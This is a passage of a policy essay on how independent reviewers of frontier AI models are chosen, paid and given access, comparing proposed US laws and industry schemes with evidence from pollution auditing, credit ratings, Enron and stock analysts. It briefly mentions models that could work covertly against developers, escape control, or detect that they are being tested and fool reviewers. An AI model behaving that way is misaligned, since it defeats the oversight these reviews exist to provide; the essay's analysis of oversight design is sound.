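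SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result is useful, but a client can still leave an IVO after a harsh report. Suppose an IVO has two clients, and each pays $5 million a year under a contract that guarantees the fee whatever the report concludes. A harsh report doesn't reduce the IVO's income this year, but if the client then goes elsewhere, the IVO loses half its income next year. No rule about fees can prevent this while the client is free to leave.

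The software industry association BSA objected that SB 813 contains few objective minimum qualifications for an IVO. It also thought policymakers should first work out where independent verification is necessary. Supporters such as the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group, regard the two bills as complementary, and AB 1405 does contain firmer rules on conflicts of interest. But BSA is largely right about competence, because the law lists topics for the agency to consider and lets it decide how much expertise is enough.

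The agency's decisions are therefore an obvious target for anyone who wants to influence the system. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs what these engineers know, and rivals have some reason to object when one company asks for a rule that suits only itself. But all the companies would benefit from standards they already meet.

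Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to be a first step toward more required or expected audits. On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Hadfield was one of his advisers. Newsom has also ordered agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. If legislators adopt his recommendations quickly, California could make independent reviews compulsory before anyone knows how well the voluntary system works.

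### Connecticut and other states

Connecticut passed its own version in spring 2026. AI Frontiers describes a pilot lasting several years that companies can choose to join, in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate helps a company in court but doesn't shield it completely, so Connecticut has kept some of the legal benefit that California dropped.

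The reward is there because a voluntary system has to give companies a reason to join, and Fathom lists legal clarity among the incentives. But the more a company stands to gain from a certificate, the more reason it has to look for a lenient IVO. Suppose each of the five IVOs has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a certain unsafe product. A company that could quietly try all five would have about a 67% chance of getting a certificate from at least one. It would lose most of this advantage if it had to disclose every review it began, including those it abandoned.

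Virginia has ordered a study of the IVO model. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe.

### The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

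The July bill would require each large frontier developer to hire an auditor to certify that the company follows its own published safety framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. For the very largest developers, a licensed IVO would also judge whether that framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The White House accord does not require that judgement. BillTrack50 describes the IVO assessments as ongoing. The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

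Trahan revised the bill in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The main change reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) concerns state laws. The July bill would have barred states from imposing substantive new obligations on developers in areas including outside audits. Trahan's revision would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. If so, the IVOs would largely decide what counts as adequate.

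The Foundation for American Innovation considers this an advantage, because private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, which would only have to set the licensing criteria and step in when a catastrophe was imminent. But Commerce may not manage even this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made that complaint about the July bill. Licensing a few IVOs takes fewer people than testing every model, but an official who cannot evaluate a model will struggle to tell whether an IVO has evaluated it well. The government therefore needs some of the same scarce experts either way.

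Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Hashim and colleagues report that IVOs would do the testing under the bill, but that a developer would need approval, not just a favorable IVO report, before releasing an advanced model.

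The market critics would also object to this approval process. But Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, and a startup might prefer a published process to the administration's confidential framework.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also written a bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each covered developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to report them to the department within 72 hours.

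Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if the model threatened an imminent and foreseeable disaster that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, including some on outside evaluation.

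Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei's second essay on pacing, which opposed overriding stricter state rules, came about six weeks after the leak. The essay's outline for legislation included independent testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

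Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires evidence of what an industry intended, and a leaked draft is unusually good evidence of that. It shows that Anthropic privately asked for tight limits on the government's power to block models and for one federal rule to replace some state ones. Anthropic's apparent change of position on state laws is less reassuring because it came only after the leak. But the draft would have made outside reviews compulsory for Anthropic itself, and Politico found that the draft's language on dangers mirrors California's laws. Anthropic also points out that it had advocated the same policies since June. Congress has not passed any of this, so the draft cannot show that Anthropic has turned policy away from the public interest.

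Fathom thinks OpenAI's blueprint, published around the same time as Anthropic's June proposals, separates the developer from the reviewer least. OpenAI would have each developer retain its own auditor, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would set only the method of the audit. Anthropic's framework would have CAISI set the safety outcomes too, and it includes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom promotes a rival model, so it has an interest in this ranking, but the distinction between method and outcomes matters because an auditor who follows an approved method can still end up measuring a model against the developer's own idea of what is safe enough.

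### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act would remove more of the developers' powers over reviewers than any of these bills. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released an outline in November. Jacobs said in the press release that no industry gets to police itself and that AI shouldn't be the exception (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft has followed, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The government would set the safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

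These evaluators would have authority that METR lacks, although Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implied that METR has it. A developer could not choose the evaluators, stop paying them or ask them to leave.

The main objection is that the government may not be able to do the work. Expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved to private companies, and Fathom argues that government cannot keep up with the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, warned that a requirement for federal approval would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

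Yet in the same comments, the institute says it thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at the current scale, since there are only about five frontier labs and a system of private assessors would have to start almost from scratch. This seems plausible to the extent that the shortage is of qualified people, since private IVOs would be trying to hire the same people. The argument for private reviewers gets stronger as the number of companies grows, because a few government teams that might cover five developers could not cover 500 companies building products on those developers' models.

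Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

### An industry-funded standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), rather than a government agency or a set of competing firms. The American brokerage industry funds FINRA to oversee its own members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

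Under the plan described in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), frontier companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, it would be required for companies to deploy their models in the United States.

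Under this plan, no developer could shop around among reviewers or dismiss one whose findings it disliked. Reviewers would also have more time for testing than they often get now. Thirty days is about 21 business days, slightly more than the 20 that are often necessary according to AEF-1. But 30 days is the upper limit in Hassabis's plan, and reviewers would have less time if a company submitted its model later.

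The main worry is funding, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to credit rating, where the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. FINRA partly addresses this by requiring public members to outnumber industry representatives on its board, so the industry pays but lacks a majority. Nguyen and colleagues reply that public members can also acquire conflicts of interest, and that the board's priorities may slowly drift away from the public's. They also warn that a single body with early access to every lab's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

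One proposal is to divide the money according to its use. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, which every reviewer needs and which does not determine who passes. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the evaluations, perhaps combining RAND's experience of classified research with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy and Technology. California's working groups would conflict with this proposal because they include company engineers in identifying standards for the state. The concern there is influence rather than money, but the risk is similar.

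### Insurers

AI Frontiers would have insurers assess the developers. A law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and an insurer would have to estimate a developer's risk before setting its premium. The developer would still pay for the assessment through its premiums, and would presumably choose its insurer. But an insurer that was too lenient would lose money when claims came in, whereas a lenient IVO would keep its fee, although it might later lose its licence.

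This is an improvement for harms that an insurer can afford to cover. If there is a 10% chance that a model will cause $500 million of damage, an insurer that covers the full amount expects to lose $50 million, the same as the public would without insurance, so it has good reason to investigate the model and demand better safeguards.

The incentive is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million of it, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. The insurer might not pay even the full $1 billion, because a catastrophe might bankrupt it.

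Defenders of the idea could answer that the law can require more cover and that insurers can pool their capital to provide it. This would help, although no pool of capital could cover the extinction that some AI researchers fear. Insurers would also have little experience of AI disasters on which to base their prices. For now, insurance looks more promising for hacks and faulty products than for the dangers that led people to call for reviews of frontier models.

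### How the proposals compare

The table covers the arrangements for which the division of powers is clearest. "Presumably" marks an inference from how the arrangement would work.

| Proposal | Who selects | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can dismiss | What supporters say prevents capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer, presumably | Developer | Developer | An independent board committee oversees the work |
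| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Developer, from IVOs the state designates | Developer, at market rates | Developer, by contract | Developer; the state can end the designation | Fees cannot depend on results, and auditors must avoid conflicts of interest |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Developer | Developer, presumably by contract | Developer, presumably | The state sets the safety goals and approves the IVOs |
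| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | The law requires assessments of the largest developers | Government, by revoking the licence; presumably also the developer, by switching | IVOs compete, and bad ones lose their licences |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government, presumably | The law | Government | The reviewers work for the public |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body does the testing | Industry | Developers at first; later a condition of deployment | No single developer | Public members outnumber industry on the board, as at FINRA |
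| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, presumably | Developer, through premiums | Developer, presumably as a condition of cover | Insurer, presumably | The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk |

Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act would use IVOs, but the government would decide whether a model could be released. The European code of practice calls for independent assessments in some cases, which limits a developer's freedom to go without any reviewer.

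### Dismissal, and who audits the auditors

A developer rarely needs to dismiss a reviewer openly, because it can let the contract lapse or give the reviewer less access to the next model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A developer can therefore drop a reviewer at each new release without explaining why.

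One proposal would have a developer commit to several years of funding and access in a single agreement, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Developers and reviewers could write such agreements now, without a new law or agency, which makes this one of the easier changes to adopt. It would help with most of the arrangements in the table.

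But long agreements also protect bad reviewers, so someone other than the developer must be able to remove a reviewer who is incompetent or overly friendly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors" to examine the reviewers' work. California's Government Operations Agency will do a small part of this job when it decides whether to suspend an IVO, because it must consider the IVO's competence and integrity as well as its conflicts of interest.

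The industry could try to influence the auditor of auditors too, so this proposal might only move the problem up a level. But the body would have no developers as clients and would not have to please any of them to stay in business. It could also compare how different reviewers handled similar models, so a reviewer that passed everybody would stand out. However, it would need to see the confidential evidence on which a reviewer relied to check an audit properly. If developers could refuse to share that evidence, the body could judge only how well the reviewer had written the report.

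## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

Developers choose their own reviewers under nearly every current arrangement, and often pay them too. Critics infer that these reviewers will be lenient. This is a reasonable guess, but reviewers may also care about doing the work well, their reputations or the law. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors at some plants but not others.

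### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

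Nobody involved thought the scheme worked. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. Many auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

The economists ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

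1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

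Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants that were under the old rules, so the economists could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors made numbers up. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in the air, and that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

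Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A reviewer's good record under one contract may be a poor guide to how it would behave under another.

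Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the economists give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

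Honest reports probably changed the plants' behavior because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. The White House accord gives nobody comparable power over AI developers, so better reviews might change their behavior less.

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell for certain which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant under the new rules got all four and there were too few plants to test them separately. One clue is that auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before accuracy affected their pay. Another is that their reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The threat of a re-check seems to have helped too, since auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after engineers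 had recently checked their work.

The economists also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a central fund does little good, because auditors known for leniency will still get the most work. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the readings will skip some of them. Without re-checks, a plant can secretly pay the auditor. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a company's power to choose and pay its reviewer can corrupt reviews, and that changing the whole arrangement can fix most of the problem. It is much weaker evidence for any single reform, such as a central fund.

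Many AI reviewers could earn more at a developer, which suggests that they care about the work itself and may be less lenient than Gujarat's auditors were. But a reviewer who wanted to please a developer could choose an easier test or describe an alarming result as preliminary, without inventing any data. An engineer can check a reading of dust in a chimney by repeating it two weeks later, but no similar check exists for a judgement that a model would never deceive its developer. Leniency would probably be milder in AI than in Gujarat, and much harder to detect.

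### How shopping inflates honest ratings

Letting a company choose its reviewer can distort reviews even if every reviewer is honest. The standard example is credit rating, in which agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 6 out of 10. Agencies make honest mistakes, so each is equally likely to give it 5, 6 or 7. If the issuer asks one agency and publishes its score, the published score will average 6, which is correct. Now suppose the issuer asks three agencies and publishes only the highest score. There is a 70% chance that at least one will give it a 7, and the published score will average about 6.7, even though no agency lied or was careless.

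The inflation gets worse when the bond is hard to judge. If three agencies are each equally likely to say 3, 6 or 9, independently of one another, a single agency's score averages 6, but the highest of the three averages 8. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) formally models this effect. Agencies tend to agree about simple assets, so issuers gain little by getting several ratings. As assets become more complex, the agencies disagree more, and the published ratings become biased even though each agency's own estimates are not.

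If investors knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, they could correct for the bias, for example by marking down a score that was the best of three. But in the model, and often in real life, they take the published score at face value.

Even good evaluators of frontier models disagree about what a test result means, so a developer could gain a lot by quietly commissioning three reviews of the same question and publishing the most favorable. OpenAI has given its current reviewers different assignments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, METR will look at its largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. These separate assignments give OpenAI little chance to pick the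 answer it likes best. But since no reviewer will repeat another's work, a lenient review is unlikely to be noticed.

Shopping around may also make reviewers more lenient, because an agency that keeps losing business to more lenient rivals has a reason to match them. This is roughly what happened in Gujarat.

### Does reputation keep paid reviewers honest?

Defenders of paid reviewers usually argue that a reviewer's main asset is its reputation. Companies won't pay a rating agency for ratings that investors no longer believe, so an agency that flatters its clients will eventually lose its business.

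In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Federal Reserve economists Covitz and Harrison (2003) tested whether rating agencies protect valuable clients by delaying downgrades. If they did, the price of a client's bond would already have fallen by the time the downgrade came. Covitz and Harrison found little sign that agencies did this for their more valuable clients, and concluded that concern for reputation was the stronger influence.

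Two later studies suggest the opposite. Duflo and colleagues summarize work by Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams within one rating agency. Both teams judged collateralized debt obligations, complicated bundles of debt that lost enormous sums in the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. The teams had different tasks, so commercial pressure may not fully explain the gap, but they worked for the same agency and shared its reputation.

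Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that the agency's business interests affected its ratings, although companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

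These findings can all be true. Covitz and Harrison studied ordinary corporate bonds, which are fairly simple and numerous enough that investors can compare many ratings with what later happened. Each client is also usually a small part of an agency's business. The debt bundles were new and complicated, and the agencies had collected their fees before investors discovered that the ratings were wrong. Reputation should therefore restrain reviewers best when mistakes come to light quickly and reviewers can afford to lose any one client. Neither condition holds in frontier AI, where the worst failures may be rare and there are few clients.

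It also matters whose opinion the reviewer depends on. Gujarat's auditors had reputations too, but a reputation for leniency won them business because the plants hired them. An AI reviewer's reputation will restrain it if its income depends on people who want the truth, such as donors, insurers or the public. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, put the problem to CNBC as a question an auditor might ask after an unfavorable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

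Some reforms make a reviewer's fee independent of the result. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. But an issuer could still choose a different agency for its next bond, just as a developer can switch reviewers under California's SB 813.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

A reviewer can also sell other services to the company it reviews. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid debts and overstated profits, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen collapsed the following year, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court later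 overturned the conviction, but by then little of the firm remained.

One case cannot show that the consulting caused the bad audits, since the audit fee alone was large enough to make Enron a client worth keeping. But Enron is a good reason to doubt that reputation is enough to keep auditors honest, because Andersen had one of the most valuable reputations in its profession. The partners who handled the Enron account benefited from keeping it, while the whole firm suffered when the accounts turned out to be false.

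In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a private nonprofit body to oversee auditors. The act left companies free to choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked for a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

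### Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded reviewer, and also does other business with it. Anthropic announced the reviews on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's staff would assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

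Anthropic and Accenture were already close partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group, for which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in the tool's largest deployment to date. The two companies would sell products together to clients in banking, health care and government.

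In one respect this conflict of interest is worse than Andersen's. Accenture sells services built on Claude, so a report that Claude is dangerous could reduce Accenture's sales even if Anthropic took the report well. Andersen's consultants didn't need to persuade anyone else to buy from Enron. But Accenture also installs Claude in its clients' systems and would share the blame if Claude did damage there. It therefore has a strong reason to find Claude's faults, but much less reason to publicize them.

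Anthropic treats Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification, because a firm that sees how businesses use AI may notice risks that a laboratory would miss. This is plausible, but a firm could also gain that experience by selling a rival's models. Anthropic and Accenture did not mention the potential conflict in their press releases, NPR found. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the open letter on embedded reviewers. The letter set three minimum conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Frontier companies should not own or govern the reviewer, have other significant business with it, or tie any reward to its findings. Accenture fails the second condition.

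Anthropic has been more candid about the payment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company conceded in the same announcement that such work should not be funded this way. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed this in its June policy framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. In October, Anthropic listed four conditions for outside reviewers of frontier models, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. One was that they be economically and operationally independent of the company, which Accenture does not seem to be.

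Anthropic could reply that no pooled fund exists yet, and that a reviewer with a conflict of interest is better than no reviewer. This is right as long as readers know about the conflict and adjust for it. If Accenture reports a serious problem with Claude, people should take the report very seriously, because Accenture had strong reasons not to write it. A clean report deserves less confidence. In the earlier example, a clean report from a neutral reviewer who catches half of all dangerous models lowers a 20% chance of danger to about 11%. If commercial pressure leads the reviewer to keep quiet about half the dangerous models it catches, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 16%. The review still has some value, but it reduces the chance of danger by less than half as much as a neutral one.

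The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other reviewers and Accenture can work for other developers. Working for other developers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fees, but it would do little to reduce Accenture's ties to Anthropic through their joint business group.

### METR and the Hugging Face inquiry

A developer can choose a reviewer without paying it. In late August, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR said it accepted no payment for the work, according to CNBC.

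METR could afford to refuse developers' money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But donations on that scale would not replace what the companies plan to spend, which is at least $200 million a year from Anthropic alone. If every reviewer refused developers' money, there would probably be far fewer reviews, unless somebody else paid for them.

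METR was not wholly independent of OpenAI even though it refused the money. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free access give it an incentive to maintain good relations. OpenAI also chose METR, which presumably wants to be chosen again. A reviewer that values access more than money could be as reluctant to offend a developer as one that needs the fee.

A recent report on Anthropic offers some evidence that METR will publish findings that are awkward for a developer that invited its review. Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview its researchers. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding was awkward because, while METR was still working on the assessment,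 Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

However, Anthropic may not have minded the finding much. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be pleased to hear that it was speeding up. Nobody has yet seen what METR would do with a finding that could delay an important release.

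Hugging Face, as the victim of the attack, had at least as good a claim as OpenAI to choose the investigator. It might have picked METR too, since few organisations could do the work. But METR would then have owed its role to somebody who wanted to know what went wrong, and OpenAI would have been less able to avoid a harsher critic. The Gujarat experiment changed selection and payment together, so it can't show how much changing selection alone would help.

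### Goodfire and the possibility of a sale

Goodfire, the only for-profit startup among OpenAI's four embedded reviewers, has a different kind of financial tie. Soon after OpenAI named the four in November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer.

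A senior OpenAI manager had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the report. That price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The companies did not agree on a sale. The Information based its account on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the outlets that repeated it relied on that report, so the exact terms are less certain than the fact that OpenAI chose Goodfire.

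If the account is right, the prospect of a sale could influence Goodfire far more than any fee. A $5 billion offer would be worth $3.75 billion more to Goodfire's shareholders than the February valuation. If a harsh report made such an offer two percentage points less likely, it would cost them $75 million on average. This would matter even if Goodfire were not negotiating with OpenAI, as long as its owners thought OpenAI might come back.

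Goodfire turned the money down for business reasons, not to protect its independence as a reviewer. Its managers reportedly believed the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed separate and sold its technology to several AI developers. Goodfire therefore hopes to sell to the same companies it might review. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. That is probably too little to give Anthropic much influence, but it means that OpenAI's main rival owns part of one of OpenAI's reviewers.

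OpenAI presents Goodfire as one of its independent assessors and has said that these assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Yet Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair. That would matter little if OpenAI had hired Goodfire only to improve its models, since a company may hire whoever it likes to find its mistakes. But a supplier may be the wrong party to tell the public whether its customer is safe, even if its work is excellent.

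### What a pooled fund would have to pay for

Almost everyone in this dispute says reviewers should depend less on the companies they review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A pooled fund is the obvious candidate. Each developer might contribute according to its revenue, and someone else would choose which reviewers to pay, so no developer could punish a reviewer by withholding payment.

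But a flat fee from a neutral fund gives a reviewer no particular reason to work hard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model this problem mathematically in *Both Eyes Open*. In their model, a private AI regulator can spend heavily on good tests or spend little and catch nothing. Developers see which it chose, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. If the government cannot tell good regulators from bad ones and pays them all the same, the bad ones make more profit.

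Paying regulators only for the dangers they catch can also fail. Suppose thorough testing costs $3 million and the government pays $10 million for every unsafe developer caught. If the testing is so good that developers stop taking risks, a thorough regulator catches nobody and loses $3 million, while a lazy one loses nothing. The thorough regulator eventually stops testing thoroughly, and developers can then go back to taking risks.

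Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, except when they miss unsafe behavior that they should have found. In the same example, the thorough regulator would earn $10 million and keep $7 million, while a lazy one would go unpaid whenever the government discovered a miss. The scheme rewards a regulator for deterring bad behavior as well as for detecting it, but it works only if the government can discover the misses. The recommendation comes from a model rather than an experiment, though the accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked on a similar principle and seems to have helped.

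In Gujarat, engineers could find what auditors had missed by going back to the plant. A second team of AI reviewers could likewise repeat a random share of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, which would expose invented results and careless work. Repeating the tests would be less useful if the model detected that it was being tested, because both teams would probably be fooled in the same way. A reviewer paid for matching the second team would also have little reason to try an unfamiliar test, even though such a test might be the only way to find a danger nobody had thought of.

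## Does control over access change what reviewers find and say?

A developer can reward a reviewer with access instead of money. Anyone who reviews frontier AI in depth needs unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff, and only the developer can supply them. NPR reported that METR, for example, refuses the companies' money but concedes that its free use of their products is a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

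Reviewers may miss a danger if they see too little, and those with extensive access may soften their reports to keep it. There is good evidence that AI reviewers often see too little, but hardly any about softening, because a toned-down report looks just like a report of a mild problem. Softening is easier to study among stock analysts, because they also depend on the companies they judge and anyone can check their forecasts later.

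### Stock analysts and the companies they rate

Securities analysts give opinions on whether to buy or sell a company's shares. They also forecast its earnings, and those forecasts can be checked within months. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, used the forecasts to test whether managers give more information to analysts who recommend their companies favorably. Such information helps analysts forecast earnings, so if managers do this, an analyst who issues a favorable recommendation should afterwards become more accurate about that company, compared with other analysts.

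The University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) describes a study by Chen and Matsumoto of about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who upgraded a company gained significantly more in relative accuracy than analysts who downgraded it. A second test, of how often analysts issued forecasts alone or alongside others, gave a consistent result. Matsumoto said that managers can bar analysts from meetings, ignore their phone calls, cancel appointments and refuse to answer their questions on conference calls.

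Chen and Matsumoto did not observe managers doing any of these things. Green, Jame and colleagues point out in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014) that this study and several others measure access only indirectly. An analyst who starts following a company more closely might become more enthusiastic and more accurate without any help from managers.

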